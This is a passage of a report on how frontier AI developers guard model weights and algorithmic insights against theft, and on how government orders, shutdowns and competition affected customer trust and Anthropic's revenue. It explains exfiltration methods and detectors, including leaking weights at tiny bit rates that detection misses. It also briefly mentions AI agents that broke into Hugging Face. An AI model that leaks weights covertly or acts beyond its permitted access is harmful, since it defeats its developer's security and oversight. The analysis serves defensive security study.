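The limit can be low because text takes up little space. At about four bytes per token, a group of servers generating 100,000 tokens per second sends only 3.2 megabits per second. Even if a thief used all of that capacity and customers got no answers, copying the weights would take 29 days.

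Anthropic limits outgoing data to protect its weights, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such limits were extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The concern about legitimate use is more convincing for models that produce video or large files than for a text service.

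A thief who controls a server might hide the model's weights in ordinary answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested a way to catch this by checking the model's responses. The method quickly caught the less informed attackers in the test, but missed some who leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, our servers would need about 85 years to leak a terabyte, but fewer than 9,000 tokens to leak a 256-bit encryption key. The method therefore protects weights much better than small secrets.

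### RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 employees of frontier AI companies, and defined five security levels by the attackers each should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added defences |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted weights, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
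| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Several people must approve sensitive access |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights |

Each level includes the defences of the levels below it. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. If a thief had a 30 percent chance of getting past any one layer (an invented figure), the chance of getting past all of them would be 9 percent at SL3, 0.8 percent at SL4 and less than 0.01 percent at SL5. The chances would be higher if one person could defeat several layers, as a trusted employee might.

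In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable, and its security levels are still in use. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which security experts created with frontier developers and government partners, starts with work that takes years to plan, such as building secure facilities. Some of its requirements differ significantly from current practice, so developers probably don't meet them all yet.

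None of the five closed developers appears to have publicly claimed a particular RAND security level in 2026. The most comparable claim dates from May 2025, when Anthropic introduced what it calls ASL-3 protections with Claude Opus 4. These are meant to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, but not the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. That is roughly SL3 with weaker protection against insiders.

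The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that a few might have begun on SL4. This is one person's guess about information that developers keep private. If it is right, most developers should not expect to stop an intelligence agency that is determined to steal their weights.

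### What has leaked so far

RAND counts one clear case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. In both cases the developer had already shared copies outside the company, so neither was a theft from a closed developer's own systems.

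The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from employees' discussions, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told employees and the board about the intrusion that April. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer information and they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the intrusion in July 2024.

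OpenAI did disclose a later breach that affected customers. In November 2025 it said an attacker had taken data from Mixpanel, a company it used to analyse traffic on its API website. The data included some API customers' names and email addresses, but no conversations, passwords or payment details.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, moved more than 500 confidential files to his personal cloud account over about a year, starting in May 2022. The files described the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains large AI models, and some contained chip designs. Reports of the case don't mention model weights.

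Ding seems to have had a commercial motive. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Rongshu, a young Chinese company, offered to make him its chief technology officer, and that he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, in 2023. Zhisuan wrote in one document that "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either company.

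Prosecutors charged Ding, a former Google engineer, in March 2024. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says the theft was "for the benefit of the People's Republic of China". On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

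The timing of the evidence probably mattered, because Chhabria considered what Ding intended between May 2022 and April 2023, and Ding applied to a Chinese government-backed talent programme only later in 2023. Prosecutors can therefore show that an employee took secrets to a Chinese company and still fail to prove espionage.

The trade-secret convictions carried up to 10 years in prison per count. On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort", although his August ruling had described it as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). The second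 description should worry developers more, because it would mean that even a disorganised thief was able to take 500 files.

Ding is appealing his conviction, and the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies, including Zhisuan and its investor MiraclePlus, a start-up programme. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions egregious and said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

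Unlike a prison sentence for Ding, sanctions can penalize investors who never worked at Google, and the government can impose them without proving its case to a jury.

A limit on outgoing data would hardly have slowed Ding, who spread the transfer of his 500 files over a year. Assuming an average of 2 megabytes per file, all 500 would take eight seconds to transfer at 1 gigabit per second.

### Suppliers and contractors

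In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small number of organisations, including Apple and Goldman Sachs, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because it could be used in cyberattacks. An unauthorised group was soon using it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg. The group found Mythos partly by using information from an earlier breach at Mercor, a start-up that helps developers train models.

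Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access to its Mythos model through a supplier's systems (eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026)). It had no evidence that the access had affected its own systems, according to IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). The group that reportedly gained access said it used the model regularly but not for cybersecurity work. Anthropic's records might show whether this is true, but outsiders can't check.

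The group could use Mythos but did not obtain its weights, so Anthropic could still block the group's access. But Fortune reported on 23 April that the group still had access. Jeff Brown, a security expert quoted by IANS, called the breach "almost disappointing in its ordinariness". The restriction on access had failed without any theft of weights.

A supplier's breach can also affect several developers at once, because companies that provide training data often work for more than one of them. A developer can check its suppliers' security, and RAND's SL3 requires suppliers to be about as secure as the developer. Meeting that standard may be difficult for a young company that relies on many temporary workers.

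### The cost of secrecy

Developers also have to protect what RAND calls algorithmic insights, the techniques that improve models or make them cheaper to train. Among the language models from 2012 to 2023 that RAND cites, better techniques halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A company whose techniques were 16 months out of date would need four times as much computing to match a competitor. If the competitor spent $100 million on computing, the company would have to spend $400 million, so stealing a few ideas could save it $300 million.

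Algorithmic insights are harder to guard than model weights because a researcher can explain one in conversation. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means giving each employee only the information the job requires, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The paper extends RAND's five security levels to these insights and concludes that developers can probably begin the measures in the first three levels now. The top two could require government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

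Compartments slow research because people can't build on work they don't know about. If they slowed a developer by 10 percent (an assumed figure), it would be about five weeks behind after a year. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released their November models within nine days of one another, so a developer five weeks behind could easily lose its lead. Secrecy rules may also put off researchers, who can move to a competitor with fewer rules.

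A developer that pays for better security bears the whole cost, but the public gets some of the benefit, since a stolen model could help someone attack other people's computers. Competition therefore pushes developers to spend too little on security. OpenAI put security first after its agents broke into Hugging Face, accepting stricter controls "at the cost of research velocity", according to Conger's *Autonomous Threat*. But by then the harm weak controls could do was obvious.

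RAND's experts disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, while others thought cutting access that sharply was unnecessary or impractical. Software that lets researchers work with a model without copying its weights could make limiting access less disruptive.

Selling through cloud companies adds to the risk of theft because more organisations run the model. If four places each had a 2 percent annual risk of theft, the combined risk would be about 8 percent. A developer that kept the weights in one place would face less risk but would have fewer ways to sell the model. However, large cloud companies may have better security than the developer, so moving the weights out of their data centres could make theft easier.

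RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing, which protects weights while a model is running, so that even the machine's operator should not be able to read them. In mid-2024 the technology was not ready for commercial use with large models. It would reduce how much a developer has to trust its cloud partners, but would not stop an employee or contractor from leaking documents they are allowed to read.

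## Effects on customers' trust and competitive position

Regulation, lawsuits, government orders and copying hurt a developer's business mainly by driving customers away or helping competitors catch up. Customers who lose trust in a developer may still stay, because switching may cost too much or the alternatives may be worse. Their needs depend on what they have stopped trusting. A bank that fears another shutdown needs a second supplier, while one that worries about its confidential files needs different contract terms.

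### Whether the service will stay available

Zapier, a company that sells automation software, polled 500 US executives in 2026. According to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, 47 percent expected their companies to stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier shut off service tomorrow, and 27 percent said they relied on AI suppliers for nearly all of their operations. With a random sample of 500, the first figure would be accurate to within about 4 percentage points, but the executives were guessing how their companies would cope. Zapier also benefits from worry about depending on one supplier, since its software connects customers to many AI services.

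The poll measured dependence rather than trust. A company that has built its systems around a supplier's model may rely heavily on that supplier even while distrusting it.

The Fable 5 shutdown in June was a partial test. Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the software company Avantra, told ITPro that teams that had planned for any model to disappear "barely noticed", while everyone else had to scramble. This was his impression and was not based on a count. The test was also fairly mild, because Anthropic's other models kept working and most customers could fall back on Opus 4.8.

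A second supplier greatly reduces a customer's downtime if the two suppliers fail for unrelated reasons. If each is unavailable for 18 days a year, about 5 percent of the time, both would be out at once for less than one day a year. But the failures may be related. The US government restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026, so a customer who used one as a backup for the other had less protection than this calculation suggests.

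The best-documented switch is the Pentagon's, though the Pentagon is not an ordinary customer. On 15 June it said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider" (Fortune, 2026). This was 57 percent of the way through the 180 days, starting on 5 March, that it had given its staff to remove the products. The Pentagon had an interest in making the switch look easy, and it didn't define "workflow". Even so, the announcement suggests that a very large organisation can replace a closed model within months if it has to.

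Programmers combine models more casually. Florian Brand told Lambert in July that he liked the simple code that Moonshot's Kimi K3 wrote, but that OpenAI's Codex found unusual cases that Kimi had missed. He suggested using Kimi as the main agent and the cheaper GLM 5.2 for smaller jobs.

Open models' share of text traffic on Vercel, a platform for software developers, rose from 13 percent in April 2026 to more than half in August, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Both the Fable shutdown and the release of Kimi K3 happened in that period. Some customers may have switched because they wanted a model that nobody could withdraw, while others probably just wanted a lower bill. In August, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) described customers who had reportedly chosen cheaper alternatives to Anthropic's top model. They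 may not have left Anthropic, which advises most customers to start with Opus 5.5 and use Fable only for the hardest work.

An open-weight model doesn't guarantee a reliable service either. In the week after K3's release, many users complained of constant errors from Moonshot's overloaded API. Customers could avoid the API by running the model themselves once the weights were available, but Brand said that just loading them would take a full server of Nvidia's B300 chips.

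Contracts offer limited protection. Charles Radclyffe, who runs the software company EA Global AI, advises buyers to ask how much notice they will get before a major change to a model. Such notice would help with an ordinary model retirement, but it would not have helped in June, when Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with a government order.

### Whether allied governments will look elsewhere

The June order gave other governments a concrete reason to worry about American models. It covered all foreign nationals, so on its face it applied even to staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that such restrictions give countries a strong incentive to develop their own frontier models or turn to less restrictive partners.

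That prediction is about incentives and isn't evidence of what governments did. Some efforts to reduce dependence on American AI began well before the order. Swiss universities released an open model, Apertus, in September 2025, and France's armed forces ministry had an agreement with Mistral by January 2026. A similar announcement after June therefore wouldn't show that the Fable order caused it. It would be stronger evidence if an allied government moved existing work off Claude, as the Pentagon did.

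A government that wants to stop relying on a closed model could switch to a domestic model, but that may be much weaker. A Chinese open-weight model may be capable but carries the risk of a hidden backdoor. Meta's Muse Spark Open avoids that risk, and the government could keep its own copy. It would still need chips to run the model, and the most capable chips are American products that the Commerce Department also controls. The government would therefore still depend on a supplier that could refuse to sell it the next generation of hardware. This is an improvement over depending on a supplier that can cut off access in an evening, because the chips it already has would keep working.

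### Whether data stays private

Developers keep customers' conversations partly to look for misuse. Customers want them deleted, especially since a court ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users believed had been deleted. Anthropic, for example, kept data from its Fable model that business customers would have preferred it not to have, because it worried that people would use the model for cyberattacks.

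In September, Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that automatically monitors use on customers' own clouds. According to TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*, Anthropic would no longer retain Fable data from these customers but would analyse some of it where there was "substantial evidence" of misuse. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that, by 23 November, business customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

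These changes are probably better evidence than a survey would be, because Anthropic had a security reason to keep the data and still made concessions twice within three months. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi lists data retention among the reasons Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter. He does not estimate its effect, and he also blames models that users disliked and OpenAI's impressive GPT-6 Astra.

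Keeping the records with the customer also changes who can be forced to produce them. A plaintiff suing Anthropic would get less from Anthropic and might have to seek records from its customers instead. A customer controls its records but may have to find and hand over the relevant ones itself.

Customers also trust the developer not to alter their outputs secretly. Anthropic's hidden restrictions on Fable damaged that trust more directly than data retention did, because customers couldn't tell whether they were affected. When Fable returned in July, some users complained that it blocked basic biology questions and restricted ordinary coding. Anthropic had told them that some requests would go to Opus 4.8, but after the hidden restrictions they had good reason to wonder whether anything else had changed.

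### Whether the developer acts responsibly

Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms seems to have improved its reputation with some people. Semafor wrote in June that most of Anthropic's conflicts with the government had strengthened its standing with the engineers and technology workers it was trying to recruit. Many consumers also seem to have approved, since Claude became the top free iPhone app in the United States shortly after the February break with the Pentagon. But people also download apps out of curiosity, and the dispute gave Anthropic a lot of free publicity.

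Businesses have less reason to reward a developer for its principles. A company that shares Anthropic's concerns about autonomous weapons may still choose OpenAI, because OpenAI has a better relationship with Washington and its models seem less likely to become unavailable suddenly. Anthropic's refusal can therefore make it look like a less reliable supplier, even to customers who consider it more responsible for refusing.

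Public disclosure is a separate measure of responsibility, and the industry did badly on it before most of the 2026 disputes began. The average score in Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates what developers reveal about their models, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14. A company could score highly by publishing a detailed account of poor practices, because the index doesn't rate conduct.

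Outsiders will have little power over Anthropic if they lose faith in it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders holds one special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the board and is supposed to help balance profit against the company's public mission. But thezvi points out that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and thinks it looks like a good general governance body rather than one focused on AI safety.

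### Why revenue rose during the disputes

Anthropic's sales grew rapidly during the disputes, which suggests that the disputes did not seriously damage customers' trust. Anthropic put its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a year) at $14 billion in February, and Reuters reported, citing one source, that it had passed $65 billion by the end of July. In those months the Pentagon banned Claude and the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its best model.

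The booked revenue confirms the growth. The table uses quarterly figures from Alba, Torrence and Day's *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* (2026) and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). First-quarter revenue is the $16.29 billion that Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives for the first half of the year, minus second-quarter revenue.

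| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Average per month | Growth from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $1.6 billion | not available |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $3.9 billion | about 145% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $5.7 billion | 47% |

The shutdown could have cost Anthropic a lot of money without showing up in these figures. It lasted 18 days, about a fifth of the second quarter. If Fable would have brought in 20 percent of revenue during that time, and half of those customers used another Claude model instead, Anthropic would have lost about $230 million, or 2 percent of the quarter's revenue. That loss wouldn't be noticeable in a quarter when revenue more than doubled. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* similarly argues that two run-rate readings taken two and a half months apart can't isolate the effect of the suspension.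 Fable had also been on sale for only three days, too little time for customers to come to depend on it.

The Pentagon's ban is also a poor test, because the full ban was in force for less than a month before Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March. Anthropic had warned that it could lose "multiple billions" of dollars if government agencies and contractors left, and its growth doesn't prove that the warning was exaggerated. The D.C. Circuit upheld the narrower exclusion from Pentagon work only in late September, so its effect on sales would appear in the fourth quarter or later.

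The growth in Anthropic's number of large customers rules out a general loss of confidence. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over the previous 12 months, up from about 950 a year earlier. Many of them must have started spending heavily after the dispute with the Pentagon became public.

Growth seems to have slowed sharply after July, which is harder to blame on the government. The run rate grew by roughly 32 percent a month between February and July, when it reached $65 billion, or $5.4 billion a month. If July revenue was $5.4 billion, August and September averaged only about $5.8 billion. The July run rate may reflect only the last weeks of the month, in which case growth afterwards could have been somewhat faster, but not close to 32 percent a month.

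By then the shutdown had ended and competition was getting stronger. OpenAI had cut one of its prices to a fifth in July, Kimi K3 had come out the same month, and GPT-6 Astra followed in September. The timing fits competition better than government pressure, and so does Anthropic's response, a 20 percent cut in the price of Claude Opus in September. Government pressure might still have had a delayed effect, because a large company can take months to choose a supplier.

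### Prices and the open-weight lag

The average price of AI text processing fell 97 percent, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in late 2026, presumably per million tokens, according to Morningstar data quoted by Yeni Şafak. Prices for the best models have fallen much more slowly. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Drops New Fable At 20% Discount* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 costs only 20 percent less than its predecessor and that price has been one of the biggest complaints about Fable.

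Lower prices don't have to reduce revenue. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, thinks that even a 90 percent price cut would not shrink total spending on AI if usage kept growing at its current pace. Customers would have to buy ten times as many tokens to offset a cut that large. They might do so, but they might buy the extra tokens from competitors of the company that cut its price.

Vercel's figures suggest that Anthropic still commands a large premium over open models. Anthropic took nearly two-thirds of the money spent on the platform, although open models handled more than half of the tokens, so its customers paid at least about twice as much per token. They evidently think Claude is worth the extra money for some tasks. The premium may be smaller elsewhere, because Vercel's customers are mostly software developers and Claude is particularly strong at coding.

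How long the premium lasts depends on how quickly an equally good open model arrives. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind the frontier on average. Its more recent estimate is about four months, a small change for something this hard to measure. In January 2026 Epoch reported that Chinese models had trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023 on its capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score. The gap had ranged from 4 to 14 months.

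Brand complained to Lambert that people choose whichever benchmark supports their view, so one person can place a new open model at the frontier while another places it a year behind. For his own coding work, Brand rated Kimi K3 about level with GPT-5.4 or 5.5, when OpenAI already had GPT-5.6. Lambert added that tests of coding agents match what many customers do, but that Claude and GPT keep a larger advantage on many less common tasks. A developer could therefore lose its lead in programming but keep it in a field such as tax law.

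The lag for customers can also be longer than the release date suggests. Moonshot announced K3 before publishing the weights, and Lambert thought outside companies might need an extra month before they could run and adapt such a large model at scale. Brand partly disagreed, because open-weight developers now often give hosting companies the weights in advance.

Lambert had expected the gap to grow as models became more expensive to train, but by July he believed it was shrinking. He suspected that Chinese developers got more out of their money, though he didn't know why. One Moonshot engineer's explanation was that catching up costs less than advancing the frontier.

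### What a lead has to earn

A simple model shows why a few months matter so much. Suppose that a developer spends $2 billion on a new model and can charge extra for it only until an equal open-weight model appears. To recover its costs, it must earn

m = D / L

where D is the development cost, L is the length of the lead in months, and m is the monthly profit it earns beyond what it could make if an equal open model already existed. With an eight-month lead, m is $250 million. With a four-month lead, it is $500 million.

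| Development cost | 8-month lead | 4-month lead | 3-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $250 million a month | $500 million a month | $667 million a month |
| $4 billion | $500 million a month | $1 billion a month | $1.33 billion a month |
| $10 billion | $1.25 billion a month | $2.5 billion a month | $3.33 billion a month |

Anthropic could probably manage $500 million a month, about 9 percent of its average monthly revenue in the third quarter. It would find $2.5 billion a month, or 44 percent, much harder. Lambert used $10 billion and $4 billion to illustrate what the next generation of models might cost Anthropic and Moonshot, respectively. If he is roughly right, a four-month lead could be profitable for today's models but not for the next ones, unless revenue grows as quickly as costs.

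An 18-day shutdown uses up about 15 percent of a four-month lead. The developer then has 3.4 months to recover its $2 billion, so the profit it needs rises from $500 million to about $587 million a month. The same shutdown uses up only 7 percent of an eight-month lead.

The model holds the premium constant until it vanishes, but more realistically the premium shrinks as competitors get closer. If it fell in a straight line to zero over four months, a shutdown that began three days after launch, as Fable's did, would destroy about 27 percent of the premium's total value. The same shutdown in the last 18 days would destroy only 2 percent. But customers need time to adopt a new AI model, so the first weeks may bring in less than a straight-line decline implies.

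How much of its lead a developer loses in a shutdown also depends on how the competitor is catching up. A competitor that develops its model independently keeps working during the shutdown, so the developer permanently loses that time. A competitor that is copying the developer's model through its API has to stop too, which delays its own model and offsets part of the developer's loss. If Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on Fable 5, as the US security agencies claim, the June order also interrupted Moonshot's work.

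Anthropic's lead over other closed developers may last only weeks, since Google and OpenAI released new models within eight days of Fable 5.2 in November. This competition doesn't eliminate the price premium, because GPT-6.2 Astra costs the same as Fable 5.2, but the companies have to share the customers willing to pay it. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, so its customers seem to move on quickly once a model is no longer the best.

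### How protection against one risk adds to another

Checks against copying can cost a developer more than they save. Suppose a check extends the developer's lead over an equally capable open model from 4 months to 4.5. The check pays for itself only if it costs the developer less than 11 percent of its premium revenue. If it adds only three days, the limit is about 2.4 percent. A customer who leaves for good also won't buy the next model, so the acceptable loss is even smaller. Nobody knows how much distillation speeds up Chinese developers, so nobody can say which case is closer to the truth.

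Safeguards against misuse are different because they annoy customers without slowing down competitors. Anthropic acknowledged in June that many users considered Fable's safeguards too broad, but it had to make them stricter to end the shutdown. The change may still have been worthwhile. Stricter safeguards that cost 1 percent of the premium are worth having if they reduce the chance of another 18-day shutdown by at least 7 percentage points.

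Protecting the weights also takes time. Anthropic paused the first stage of a new model's training for more than a month while it improved its defences against theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*. If that delayed the release by a month and competitors kept to their schedules, the pause would use up a quarter of a four-month lead, more than the Fable shutdown did. On commercial grounds, it would then make sense for that model only if it prevented a theft that had at least a 25 percent chance of happening and would have wiped out the whole lead. Better security also protects later models and the public, which is a good reason to pause but doesn't help a company beat its rivals to market.

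Amazon, Google and Microsoft sold 48 percent of Anthropic's services by revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. Anthropic's ability to check who its customers are varies with how they buy access, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Anthropic could demand more information from the cloud companies, but some customers buy through Amazon because Amazon promises not to show Anthropic their requests. Stricter checks on cloud customers could help Anthropic catch more people copying its models, but could also drive some of those customers away.

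Selling through cloud companies is also expensive. Alba and colleagues report that the fees Anthropic paid to resellers rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of the year. If most of that went to the three cloud companies, they kept about a third of the $7.8 billion they brought in. The cloud companies are also Anthropic's investors, suppliers and competitors, and they can see its prices. Researchers at Amazon, one of the three, found the problem that led to the June shutdown.

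### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic had to describe its risks to investors in a filing before it sold shares to the public in November. The risks take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies have a legal incentive to list almost everything that could go wrong, because shareholders may sue over a risk they were not told about. A warning in such a filing is therefore weak evidence of how likely an event is. Anthropic's disclosures about events that had already happened are more useful.

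*The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that export restrictions like those of June could return, last longer or cover more models. Anthropic also admitted that its measures for complying with export rules had not always worked, that it had voluntarily reported violations, and that outsiders had got around its controls. These admissions weaken its position in any future dispute with the Commerce Department, which could cite them as a reason to act quickly.

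Anthropic's statements about copying are compatible, but each suits its audience. It warned investors that distillation could let competitors launch similar products at lower cost, which might reduce its advantage. Its public claim to the government was less cautious, saying that copying already helps explain how China keeps up and that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models.

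The warnings didn't deter investors. Some did cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in October, but only after seeing its recent financial results, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Anthropic then sold its shares at $83, above the range it first proposed, and they opened at $111.50 on 19 November. It raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial share sale on record. Investors seem to have worried more about slowing growth than about another government order, although a share price can't show how they weighed each risk.

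OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, so it has not had to publish a comparable account. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed its shares in June. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by the newsletter writer capefearadvisors, SpaceX's prospectus records an agreement to sell computing to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, until May 2029. xAI's owner therefore profits when Anthropic grows. But either side can cancel the agreement, which leaves Anthropic partly dependent on a company that wants to overtake it.

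Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion on computing and other purchases over the coming years, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. At its third-quarter pace, it earns about $68 billion a year. It also has $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it is in no immediate danger. But most of its customers pay by usage and can cut their spending as soon as they find something better or cheaper. Anthropic would still have to pay for most of the computing it has ordered.
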